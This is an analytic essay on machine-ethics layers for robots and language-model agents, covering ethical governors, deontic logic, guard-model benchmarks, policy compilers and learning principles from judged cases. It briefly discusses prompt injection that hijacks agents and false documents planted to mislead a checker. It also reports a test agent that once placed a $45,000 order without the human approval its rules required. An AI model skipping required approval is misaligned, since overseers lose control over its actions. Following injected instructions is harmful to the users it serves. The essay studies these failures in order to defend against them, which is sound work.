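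In W.D., this preparation settles much of the ethical question, though Tolmeijer and colleagues treat it mainly as a matter of user-friendliness. Suppose a nurse has to decide whether to give a frightened patient a bad test result tonight or wait until morning. The program may recommend waiting if the user rates the delay as a slight breach of honesty, but telling the patient tonight if the user rates it as a serious one. The user has therefore made the difficult judgement before the program applies its weights and does the arithmetic.

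Dennis and Fisher similarly found that most of the systems they compared used very simple evidential reasoning or an "oracle", a stand-in that supplies the facts in a suitable form. For example, ETHAN's planner labelled each emergency plan with any collision or breach of the Rules of the Air it would involve, and ETHAN then ranked the labelled plans.

Supplying the facts is a sensible way to test the rules, because if a robot makes a bad decision and both its facts and its rules are in doubt, nobody can tell which to fix. But a success shows only that the rules work when the facts are right, not that a robot would behave well in a hospital.

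### Listening for anger

*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) proposed a governor that would work from real cues. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, so a patient may look blank while upset, and caregivers may misread them. Shim and Arkin wanted a robot to observe conversations between patients and caregivers and step in when someone's dignity was at risk. Their governor therefore monitors people's behaviour, whereas Arkin's original governor checked a robot's proposed actions.

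They drew six rules from clinical manuals:

| Concern | What triggers the rule |
|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for a set time |
| Foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of offensive words |
| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from remarks such as "uh-huh" |
| Withdrawal | The patient stays too quiet for too long |
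| Leaving | A pressure sensor finds the patient's seat empty for too long |
| Safety | The situation matches a risk on a list prepared for this patient |

The yelling rule shows how the design works. During the first few minutes, the robot measures the patient's average volume $\alpha$ in decibels. The rule is triggered when the current volume $v$ satisfies

$$v > \alpha + \tau_{\text{voice}}$$

for longer than a time limit $\tau_{\text{time}}$. Starting from the patient's own average keeps a naturally loud person from counting as angry. The time limit on the empty seat is a similar precaution, because a patient who shifts position may briefly take their weight off the sensor. Shim and Arkin left the values of the yelling thresholds to be found by experiment.

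However, a microphone measures only volume, so the robot must infer anger from volume and then a threat to dignity from anger. A patient might be speaking up for a caregiver who is hard of hearing. The withdrawal rule is even less reliable. Pettinati and Arkin (2018), in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, explain that the disease can limit expression across all nonverbal channels, and that even experienced caregivers then see patients as more depressed and less extroverted than patients without the condition. A robot that mistakes quietness for reluctance could misjudge patients in the same way, though it was meant to correct such misjudgments.

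The limits of sensing also influenced which rules the robot had. Shim and Arkin chose these six partly because a robot could systematically detect when one was broken, and they postponed subtler signals, such as a slight change in the nuance of a sentence. As a result, five of the six rules apply only to the patient, and the sixth mentions the caregiver only as someone who might be in danger. A caregiver who talks down to a patient in a calm voice breaks none of them, although such behavior is closer to the stigma the project was trying to reduce.

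The group later ran the governor on a humanoid robot and recorded videos of simulated interventions. According to *Intervening Ethical Governor*, a page on Shim's website, they showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about the robot's behaviour. Torres (2017), in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*, reported mixed views from nine older adults. They liked the robot's concern for safety but disliked its commanding and critical tone. One person imagined being told to calm down by the robot and said, "I'd smack him." They also raised privacy concerns and asked whether both parties would have consented to a robot mediator. Nobody wanted the robot to have the authority to judge patients.

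The scenes were simulated, so the interviews could show how people felt about the robot's responses but not how often it would mistake enthusiasm for anger in a real clinic. One of Torres's examples suggests that detecting anger correctly would not be enough. When a patient becomes loudly frustrated with a pill bottle, the robot says, "I understand. Let's calm down a little bit!" The useful fact is that the patient cannot open the bottle, but none of the six rules has a condition for that.

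Pettinati and Arkin's later design put an extra level between the sensors and the rules. If $S$ is the set of sensor readings over a short period, a function $f_i$ turns them into a percept $p_i$, such as a raised voice or an averted gaze. Another function, $g$, turns all the percepts $P$ into a set $X$ of current relationship states:

$$p_i = f_i(S), \qquad X = g(P)$$

In one state, the caregiver is inattentive or aggressive towards the patient. In another, one of them fails to respond to the other's feelings. This design therefore covers the caregiver's behaviour as well as the patient's, and can combine several cues before reaching a conclusion.

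Pettinati and Arkin also planned to test this step separately from the robot's interventions. Human coders would label the states in recorded interactions, and the researchers would check how many of these states the program found and how many of its findings were correct. Earlier systems had lacked such a test, but in 2018 the researchers were still setting it up.

### Judging a written description

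*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, the 2026 governor for robot arms, replaces hand-built cues with a trained model. Its input is a written description of the arm's task. DistilBERT, a small language model, estimates the probability $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ that the action is ethically unsafe, after training on a dataset called ETHICS, which contains descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The governor then calculates a risk score:

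$$R_e = 0.6\,p_{\text{unsafe}} + 0.2\,(1 - \max(\mathbf{p})) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{p})$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ contains the probabilities of the two possible answers, safe and unsafe. If the score is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task; otherwise it moves to a safe pose. This comparison is the only symbolic rule in the published algorithm.

The last two terms are supposed to account for uncertainty, but as the model becomes less confident, the middle term grows while the variance shrinks. With only two possible answers, the two terms together always add between 0.05 and 0.1, so the score is little more than a rescaled version of $p_{\text{unsafe}}$. If the model confidently classifies a dangerous task as safe, these terms barely raise the score.

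The reported test covers 2,782 descriptions:

| | Model answered "acceptable" | Model answered "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable action | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable action | 419 | 866 |

The model was correct in about 73% of cases, compared with 54% for answering "acceptable" every time. It missed about a third of the unacceptable actions and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the acceptable ones. A conservative safety filter, as the paper describes the governor, should miss fewer unacceptable actions than this, even if it raises more false alarms.

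Lowering the threshold would make the governor more cautious, but this works well only if the model's probabilities are reliable, and they seem not to be. During training, the model's loss, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes, fell below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the validation examples. A model that gave every description even odds would have a loss of 0.69, so by the later stages of training this one must often have assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

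In simulated robot tasks, descriptions of possible physical harm consistently raised the score and sent the arm to its safe pose. But somebody still has to put the relevant facts into the description, because the governor evaluates the stated intention, while other controllers detect physical hazards. If the description is "place the knife on the tray", with no mention of the hand resting there, the governor has no basis for raising the score.

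### What language models changed

Larger language models have removed much of the hand-coding that systems such as SIROCCO and W.D. required. If a customer writes that the kettle was in pieces when they opened the box, a model can record that the item arrived broken without anyone defining "broken" for it. A model with a transcript of a medical appointment might also identify the condescending caregiver, since it can respond to nuances that Shim and Arkin's robot could not detect.

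But the customer's message shows only that the customer says the kettle arrived broken. Whoever typed a case into SIROCCO usually had no reason to lie, whereas this customer wants a refund. An agent faces the same problem with every document it reads, including emails and web pages written by strangers. Better reading helps the model notice inconsistencies in a story, but it may not help the model tell a consistent lie from the truth.

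*R-Judge* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, was an early benchmark of how well models recognise risk in records of what agents did. Each record contains a user's instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the feedback it received. Trained annotators labelled each record safe or unsafe, cross-checked the labels and wrote a description of any risk. The descriptions matter because a model can label a record unsafe for the wrong reason, such as objecting to a harmless password reset when the real danger was a deleted backup.

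A complete record may show the damage an action caused, but a veto layer has to decide before the action happens. TS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Mou and colleagues, is closer to that situation. The model receives the available tools, the history so far and one proposed tool call, and has to predict whether the call would introduce a risk. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both benchmarks to evaluate guard models. Its TS-Bench cases come from two older collections, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. In AgentDojo, hidden instructions are meant to hijack an agent, while AgentHarm consists largely of harmful requests from users.

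*StepGuard* keeps the AgentHarm cases with a clear safe or unsafe label and excludes those labelled controversial or only potentially unsafe. Yuan and colleagues' annotators also worked to make their labels unambiguous. Clear labels make scoring possible, but they depend on the record containing enough information to judge safety. A checker in use will also encounter calls that nobody could label correctly from the record, and accuracy on clear cases does not show how it will handle them.

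### The same file, sent to the same address

Suppose a manager asks an office assistant built on a language model to send the March payroll file to Northgate, an accounting firm. The assistant finds Northgate's address in the contacts list and proposes to send the file. A checker receives the list of tools, the manager's request, the search result and the proposed call.

If Northgate still does the company's accounts, this is routine. But if the company ended the contract last Friday while the manager was on leave, the same call would give outsiders every employee's salary and bank details. The notice ending the contract is in a folder that neither the assistant nor the checker has opened, so the checker has the same text in both cases. Whichever answer it gives will be wrong in one of them, and a more capable model would do no better.

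Let $q$ be the proportion of requests that look like this one but in which sending the file would be wrong. A checker with no further information can do no better than always give the answer that is more often right, which leaves an error rate of

$$\min(q,\, 1-q)$$

If $q$ is 5%, allowing every transfer leads to 5 mistakes in a hundred, and blocking every transfer leads to 95. The mistakes are not equally serious, however. If a leak costs $L$ and a needless block costs $D$, blocking is better on average when

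$$qL > (1-q)D$$

At 5%, this means a leak has to be more than 19 times as bad as a needless block. That may well be true of payroll data, but an assistant that always refused to send payroll files would be little use to the manager. It would be better to find out more, by opening the contracts folder or asking whether Northgate still works for the company. Arkin's robot was likewise supposed to gather more evidence when it was unsure of a target.

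Now suppose the assistant had earlier opened an email announcing that the company had ended its relationship with Northgate, and the history given to the checker includes this email. If the checker still allows the transfer, its problem is poor judgement, and better training or a better model might fix it. Developers can tell whether a mistake comes from a lack of information or from poor judgement by adding the missing fact to a record in plain words and running the checker again. If the checker repeats its mistake, it has failed to use the information it had.

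Confusing the two can make a checker worse. If developers respond to the undisclosed contract by training the checker on similar records, all labelled unsafe, it may learn to block payroll files in general and produce false refusals. If they respond to the overlooked email by giving the checker access to more folders, it will have more text to read and more chances to miss something.

The older systems had both problems, poor judgement and missing information. If the labels were sound, the robot-arm governor's mistakes on ETHICS were mostly poor judgement, because the descriptions were meant to contain enough information to judge the action. The Parkinson's robot lacked information about silent patients, because a microphone cannot record why someone is quiet.

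Collecting more information also has drawbacks. The older adults who watched the Parkinson's robot were already uneasy about privacy. A checker that can search contracts, emails and staff records may have more access than the assistant it supervises, and anyone who can plant a false document in those files can mislead it. Asking the manager avoids most of these problems but interrupts their work, and a manager who has to confirm every file may soon start approving them without looking.

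## Writing ethical norms as rules

An ethics layer with perfect facts can still make bad decisions if its rules are wrong. Ordinary logic was enough for Arkin's governor because a proposed attack either violated a given prohibition or didn't. Many norms are harder to write down. Some specify what people should do after breaking another norm, some have exceptions, and some depend on a person's reasons for acting.

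### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic adds to ordinary logic an operator, $O$, for what ought to be the case. If $p$ stands for "the nurse tells the patient", then $Op$ means that the nurse ought to tell the patient. Permission and prohibition follow from it:

$$Pp = \neg O\neg p, \qquad Fp = O\neg p$$

The nurse may tell the patient if there is no duty not to, and must not if there is one.

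The first system of this kind, standard deontic logic, gives wrong results on most of the examples that logicians use to test it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) traces many of these failures to two principles that look harmless. The first is that duties never conflict, so if $p$ is obligatory, not-$p$ is not. The second is that if $p$ is obligatory and logically implies $q$, then $q$ is obligatory too. For example, posting a letter implies posting it or burning it, so anyone with a duty to post a letter also has a duty to post it or burn it, and could fulfil that second duty by burning it.

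In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed using deontic logic to control robots. A robot would carry out an action only if it could prove, from its ethical code and the facts, that the action was permissible. The proof would also give people an explanation they could check. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes this work as the first rule-based governor in formal logic, but reports that even simple contradictions in the rules or the situation made it hard to guarantee the robot's behaviour. In classical logic any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so a robot with one contradiction in its ethical code could prove that any action was permissible.

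### What to do after breaking a rule

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when somebody breaks another obligation. The standard puzzle about such obligations is Forrester's paradox (1984), which has three premises: Smith ought not to murder Jones; if he does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently; and he does murder Jones. The sensible conclusion is that he ought to do it gently, although he ought not to do it at all.

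Let $m$ stand for "Smith murders Jones" and $g$ for "Smith murders Jones gently". The three premises are $O\neg m$, $m \to Og$ and $m$. Standard deontic logic then goes as follows:

1. From $m$ and $m \to Og$, it follows that $Og$.
2. A gentle murder is still a murder, so $g$ implies $m$, and $Og$ therefore implies $Om$. Smith ought to murder Jones.
3. But Smith also ought not to murder Jones, and duties never conflict. The premises contradict each other, and everything becomes obligatory.

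Writing the second premise as $O(m \to g)$ avoids the contradiction but makes the premise useless. If Smith does not murder Jones, then "if he murders Jones, he does it gently" is automatically true, so the duty not to murder already implies $O(m \to g)$. For the same reason, it also implies $O(m \to \neg g)$, the duty not to do it gently if he murders Jones.

The same pattern is common in realistic rules. A company must not leak its customers' data, and if it does, it must tell them about the leak. Telling them about a leak implies that there was one, so the same three steps would produce a duty to leak the data. An agent without a workable version of the second rule has no guidance just after its first mistake, when it probably needs it most.

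Later logics mostly avoid this by giving $O$ two arguments, so that $O(g \mid m)$ means that $g$ is obligatory given $m$. Hatschka and colleagues instead attach a penalty to leaving out each duty and have a program look for the answer with the lowest total penalty, with more important duties at a higher priority level. In one of their tests, a parent who has promised to meet a friend for dinner has to take a child to hospital, and the program's answer leaves out the dinner.

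They also warn against treating a contrary-to-duty rule as an exception. In their example, a cottage should have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Shortening this to "a fence is allowed if it is white" would make a white fence as good as no fence, whereas the original rules make it only less bad than a fence of another colour. Similarly, few companies would want their agents to read a duty to report leaks as "leaks are allowed if you report them".

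### Double effect in symbols

The doctrine of double effect concerns actions with both good and bad results. It is the usual reason for thinking that a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve pain, even if the dose could shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a logic with operators for knowledge, belief and intention as well as a two-place "ought". Leaving out the agent, the situation and most of the time labels, an action $\alpha$ has to meet four conditions:

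1. It is not forbidden: $\Gamma \not\vdash O(\neg\alpha)$.
2. The good outweighs the bad by more than a set amount $\gamma$:
$$\Gamma \vdash \sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f \in \alpha_I}\mu(f,y) - \sum_{f \in \alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big) > \gamma$$
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect: $\Gamma \vdash I(f_g)$ for some good $f_g$, and $\Gamma \not\vdash I(f_b)$ for every bad $f_b$.
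4. No bad effect is a means to a good one: $\Gamma \vdash \neg(f_b \rhd f_g)$.

Here $\Gamma$ is the system's background knowledge, and $\vdash$ means "proves". The action starts the states in $\alpha_I$ and ends those in $\alpha_T$, $\mu$ is the value of a state at a given time, and $H$ is how far ahead the system looks. The informal doctrine has a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

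The conditions were tested on two trolley problems in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it only by pushing one person in front of it. Only the fourth condition gives different results in the two cases.

To decide whether one effect is a means to another, the program removes whatever is involved in the first effect and checks whether the second still happens. Switching the trolley would still save the other two if no one were on the side track, so the death there is a side effect and the program permits switching. It rejects pushing because nothing would stop the trolley without the person to push, which makes that death a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test is less intuitive when the two effects share an object, as when a bat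 hits a window and the window breaks.

The program needed only a few seconds for this, but people had supplied most of the answer. They wrote nearly 40 formulas for each case, covering things such as how a trolley moves. They set the value of each death at −1 and $\gamma$ at 0.5. They also wrote in a duty to save both people on the main track, and the agent's good intention followed from its belief that it had this duty. The program itself mainly worked out the consequences and distinguished means from side effects. Making that distinction precise enough to compute is still an achievement, since philosophers have long argued about it. But two cases cannot show that the definition would match people's judgements more widely.

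Using the doctrine outside a demonstration would require access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so its action fails the third condition. An outside observer could not tell the two cars apart. A system such as a language-model agent could report its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on its honesty. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, note that researchers have used the same logic for virtue ethics and weakness of will, and that the logic needs new methods of automated proof.

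Other systems were not limited to one principle. HERA, which Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel published in 2017, represents actions and their consequences as a causal graph and each ethical principle as a logical formula to test against it. It can therefore test the same case against several principles and get different verdicts. Given a graph of the pushing case, a utilitarian formula would allow the push because it saves more people, while double effect would forbid it. People can then at least see where the principles disagree. But as Nallur points out, a person has to build the causal graph beforehand, and the agent cannot revise it when circumstances change.

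### Rules that give way

Most everyday norms are defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides them. Defeasible deontic logic represents them using a ranking of rules and "defeaters", which block another rule without imposing a duty. For example, a hospital might forbid staff to disclose a diagnosis and add a defeater for patients who consent. If a patient consents, the prohibition no longer applies, but staff are not obliged to disclose the diagnosis. To prove an obligation, a program finds a rule that supports it, then checks that every rule against it either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule.

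In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this logic to control an agent that had learned by trial and error to play the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets and loses if a ghost catches him. When he eats a special "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version of the game adds one norm:

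$$\Rightarrow_O \neg \text{eat}(\text{pacman}, \text{ghost})$$

The agent, however, has no "eat" action. It can only stop or move in one of four directions, so further rules have to connect the norm to these actions. One rule forbids moving north if a scared ghost is within reach of the square to the north. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent chooses the remaining action from which it has learned to expect the most reward.

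Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran 1,000 games with each of several sets of norms. These results are for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
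| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the whole area around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The simple norm nearly eliminated ghost-eating, and the agent lost only the points it would have earned for the ghosts. The last norm made winning impossible because it put some of the food out of reach. The norm before it left the game winnable, but the agent had never learned to play under that restriction. When the supervisor blocked its highest-ranked move, the next-ranked move was sometimes to stop, so the agent could stand still until a ghost caught it.

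### When every move breaks a rule

Pac-Man still ate a few ghosts because he sometimes had no compliant move. If he is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, going left, going right and stopping could all end with him eating one. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. It assumes each possible move in turn to be obligatory and calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{norms applied} - \text{norms defeated}$$

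It passes on the move with the highest score, or all tied moves, and saves a report of the situation. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from a principle for resolving conflicts among the commands of the Vedas, which the Indian philosopher Kumārila discussed in the seventh century. The principle is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Counting norms is reasonable in Pac-Man, where the norms are few and similar, but in a hospital it could lead an agent to break one grave rule to avoid breaking two trivial ones.

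The supervisor also handled a version of Forrester's problem. The researchers added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must be standing still when he does. In a position where he could not avoid the risk of eating one, the supervisor recommended only stopping and still recorded a violation.

Permissions caused more trouble. Under one set of norms, Pac-Man had to avoid eating ghosts until he ate one, after which he could eat any number. He ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 43 under the plain prohibition. The supervisor controlled each of the agent's moves but had no influence over what it learned to prefer. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points affected this learning, so the agent got into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

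Later work therefore brought the norms into training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the supervisor punishes the agent for violations while it learns. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) examined the limits on the norms such methods could handle and proposed improvements. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler extended the approach to neural-network agents in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026) and questioned whether norms should have a strict order of priority. They point out that a self-driving car will never leave the garage if avoiding collisions always comes first. Their method lets much better compliance with a minor norm make up for slightly worse compliance with a major one.

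One Pac-Man experiment used two conflicting norms: eat no ghosts, but eat one before scoring 100 points. The second had priority. With one learning algorithm, the agent missed the deadline in about 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the best possible compromise. With another algorithm and the same penalties, it missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. When an agent learns its norms from penalties, the same written rules can produce very different behaviour depending on the learning algorithm.

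### Compiling policies into code

People who deploy language-model agents usually already have rules in handbooks, contracts and laws. AgentSpec requires someone to rewrite these rules in its own small language. Two other systems use a language model to do the rewriting.

The simpler system, *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), receives the rules in plain English, along with the user's request and a record of what the agent proposes to do. A language model writes a plan for checking the proposal, using similar past cases as examples, and turns the plan into a short program that determines whether the action may go ahead. GuardAgent was right more than 98% of the time on 316 requests for hospital data, where physicians, nurses and administrators are allowed to see different records, and more than 83% of the time on 200 web tasks with six rules, such as no car rental without a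 driving licence.

These rules are about as clear as rules can be, and each web user had a profile listing age, licence, vaccination and membership. The program gives the same answer every time it runs, an advantage over asking a model for a verdict. But the model writes a new program for each case, so it could misread the rule each time.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) instead translates whole policy documents in advance. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, extracts individual policies from sources such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook and turns each into a formula in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. It then repeatedly corrects formulas that do not match the original text, splits vague ones and merges duplicates. Human experts may review the results. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action, determines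 which of their conditions are true, and checks whether the action complies.

Unlike in Arkin's governor, one broken rule does not necessarily block the action. Because some of the extracted rules may be wrong, Chen and colleagues give each a weight learned from examples. The more weight of rules a situation satisfies, the higher its probability $P$ in the model, and the action passes if

$$P(\text{action taken}) - P(\text{action not taken}) \geq \epsilon$$

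They compared ShieldAgent with other checkers on records of web agents that had been safe or had fallen victim to attacks. Averaged over the two kinds of attack, the results were:

| Checker | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Broken rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in its instructions | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o checking one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% |
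| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% |

The top row shows the plain-language alternative, which often gave the right verdict without finding the rule that justified it. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, so the gap may have narrowed.

ShieldAgent's results were less impressive when it had to guide a working agent. On GitLab, a code-sharing site, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy more than doubled, from 22.8% to 50.7%, but about half still broke a rule. The best result on any of the six sites was 80.5%.

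### Leaving the rules in plain language

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, argue for leaving the rules in English and having the agent reason about them before it acts. Their scaffold puts the relevant rules into the agent's instructions in four layers. Global rules apply to every agent, and the other layers apply to a single workflow, agent or temporary situation, such as an emergency. If rules conflict, the higher layer takes precedence. Each rule comes with its reason, because Bandara and colleagues expect an agent to apply a rule more sensibly if it also has the rule's purpose. Before any important action, the agent has to consider the rules and then proceed, change its plan or refer the decision to a person.

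A test of this approach used agents that order stock for supermarkets, with seven rules and four scenarios. Each scenario ran ten times with different wording, and the agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs. The reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds per action.

One of the two errors is worrying. The procurement agent wanted to place an order for $45,000, and the rules required human approval for anything over $10,000. In one run out of ten, the agent did not refer the order to anyone, although it had retrieved the right rules and recognised the problem. A line of code comparing the two numbers would not have made this mistake. Since the agent judges its own proposals, there was no separate component to catch the error. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a deterministic check where a rule must never fail.

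Their main claim is that reasoning about rules generalises better than enforcing them from outside, but the test gives little support for it. Their evidence is a run in which an agent refused to contact an unverified supplier after a manipulative request. One of the seven rules already told the agents to contact only verified suppliers, so the case was not new. They also did not run an external checker on the same scenarios.

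### Omissions, conflicts and mistranslations

A specification gap can arise in three ways: the rules omit a case, two rules conflict, or the code does not match the meaning of the prose. Language models affect each of these problems differently.

The rules in the Pac-Man experiments omitted a case. Pac-Man and a blue ghost sometimes entered the square with a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose his move, so no rule prohibited the move, but the ghost was scared by the time they met, and Pac-Man ate it. The supervisor's reports helped the researchers find the omission and add a rule for it. Compiling rules with a language model does little to prevent such omissions, because a compiled rule covers only the cases the model identified when writing it. For instance, some of the AgentSpec rules that o1 wrote protected only the files in its examples.

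Plain-language rules should do better here. If a shop accepts returns within 30 days and a customer spent those 30 days in hospital, a model can infer that whoever wrote the rule might have wanted an exception. Language models probably reduce this kind of gap, though good measurements are lacking. But a model that can find a justified exception can also reason its way to an unjustified one, as the procurement agent seems to have done.

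Rules conflict as much as before, but the conflicts are now resolved in different places. In defeasible logic, a person has to state which rule is stronger, and anyone can read the ranking. ShieldAgent uses GPT-4o to tidy up contradictory rules during compilation and then learns weights from labelled examples, so its priorities depend partly on numbers that nobody chose directly. When rules are written in plain language, the model may resolve a conflict afresh each time it comes up.

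A fixed order of layers helps resolve a conflict between rules only if someone notices the conflict. In the supermarket example, a global rule requires human confirmation for every irreversible action, including purchase orders. A lower rule requires human approval for orders over $10,000. Read literally, the global rule makes the lower one pointless, because a person has to confirm even a $50 order. Whoever set the threshold presumably wanted small orders to go through automatically. An agent could reasonably follow either the text or the apparent intention, though the global rule's higher rank supports following the text.

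Experts, like machines, can mistranslate norms into logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe their first condition in words as "not forbidden", but their printed formula, $\Gamma \not\vdash \neg O(\neg\alpha)$, has an extra negation. On the usual reading of $O$, it accepts only actions that cannot be proved to be permitted. The extra negation is probably a slip in notation, since the program gave the intended results, but a machine that followed the printed formula would do nearly the opposite of what the words require.

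Language models now do this work far more cheaply than programmers did, which allows much larger sets of rules. The ShieldAgent benchmark draws on 1,080 rules, more than most people would check carefully. Leaving the rules in English avoids translating them into code, but the model still has to interpret them and may do so differently at different times.

It is still unclear how often compiling a policy into rules changes its meaning. Chen and colleagues had people review every label in their benchmark, but they designed its attacks to violate rules that their method had extracted. A checker could therefore score perfectly even if an extracted rule misrepresented the handbook it came from. To find such errors, researchers would have to ask people who know the handbook to judge borderline cases, then compare their verdicts with the results of the compiled rules.

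## Learning ethical principles from judged cases

Judged cases can be used to find ethical rules as well as to test existing ones. People who cannot say how much harm outweighs a given loss of freedom may still agree on what to do for a particular patient, so some system builders collected such judgments and had a program infer the rule behind them.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, turned to learning from cases after first programming an existing ethical theory. Their program JEREMY followed the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and recommended whichever action would probably produce the most net pleasure. Most ethicists reject that theory because it could justify killing one person to save five. W. D. Ross's list of duties avoids this problem by letting one duty override another, but Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition. In *An Approach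 to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) set out to learn a procedure for resolving these conflicts from cases on which ethicists agree.

### Four patients and four inequalities

The program MedEthEx covers one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and a healthcare worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score between −2 and 2 for each of three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting autonomy. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's scores.

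One patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scores (2, 2, −1) and accepting scores (−2, −2, 2). The ethicists' verdict is to accept, so the differences are (−4, −4, 3). MedEthEx learned from this case and three others:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
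| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, while denying the cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

No set of fixed weights for combining the duties fits these verdicts. Let the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy be $w_h$, $w_b$ and $w_a$, all positive. The antibiotic case requires $3w_a > 4(w_h + w_b)$, so autonomy must weigh over a third more than the other two duties together. The chemotherapy case requires $w_h + w_b > w_a$, so autonomy must weigh less than the other two together.

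MedEthEx used inductive logic programming instead, a technique that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The negative examples were the same four cases with the actions swapped. With $\Delta$ for the difference on each duty, the program learned that one action is better than another if at least one of these lines is true:

$$
\begin{aligned}
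&\Delta_a \geq 3\\
&\Delta_h \geq -1 \;\land\; \Delta_b \geq -3 \;\land\; \Delta_a \geq -1\\
&\Delta_h \geq 1 \;\land\; \Delta_a \geq -2\\
&\Delta_b \geq 3 \;\land\; \Delta_a \geq -2
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the learned principle, a healthcare worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

Suppose a new patient with a dangerous blood clot refuses a blood thinner because a neighbour wrongly told her it causes blindness. Trying again scores (2, 0, −1) and accepting scores (−2, 0, 1), so the differences in favour of trying again are (4, 0, −2). These satisfy $\Delta_h \geq 1$ and $\Delta_a \geq -2$, so the doctor should try again. Now suppose she understands the drug and refuses it for settled reasons. Accepting now scores 2 for autonomy instead of 1. The differences in favour of accepting are (−4, 0, 3), which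 satisfy $\Delta_a \geq 3$, so the doctor should accept her decision.

A one-point difference on one scale therefore reverses the verdict, and as with W.D., a person has to supply the score. MedEthEx asks the healthcare worker questions to help with the scoring, but someone still has to decide whether the patient understands her situation and is free of outside pressure, pain and irrational fear. The program does at least identify this as the question to debate.

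The scales allow only 18 cases of the dilemma, so an ethicist could have listed every verdict by hand. The benefit of learning was a short principle that anyone could test against another patient's case.

### GenEth and its five judges

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, described a more general program that builds the list in a dialogue with an ethicist. One question they applied it to was when an automated system should take control of a car from its driver. The first case, in which the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, introduced three features: collisions, staying in lane and the driver's autonomy. A later case, in which the driver is speeding to a hospital, added the speed limit and imminent harm to people.

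GenEth detects a contradiction when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. Unless one of the verdicts is a mistake, the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. This may be the program's most useful function, since it makes experts explain differences they had recognized only by intuition.

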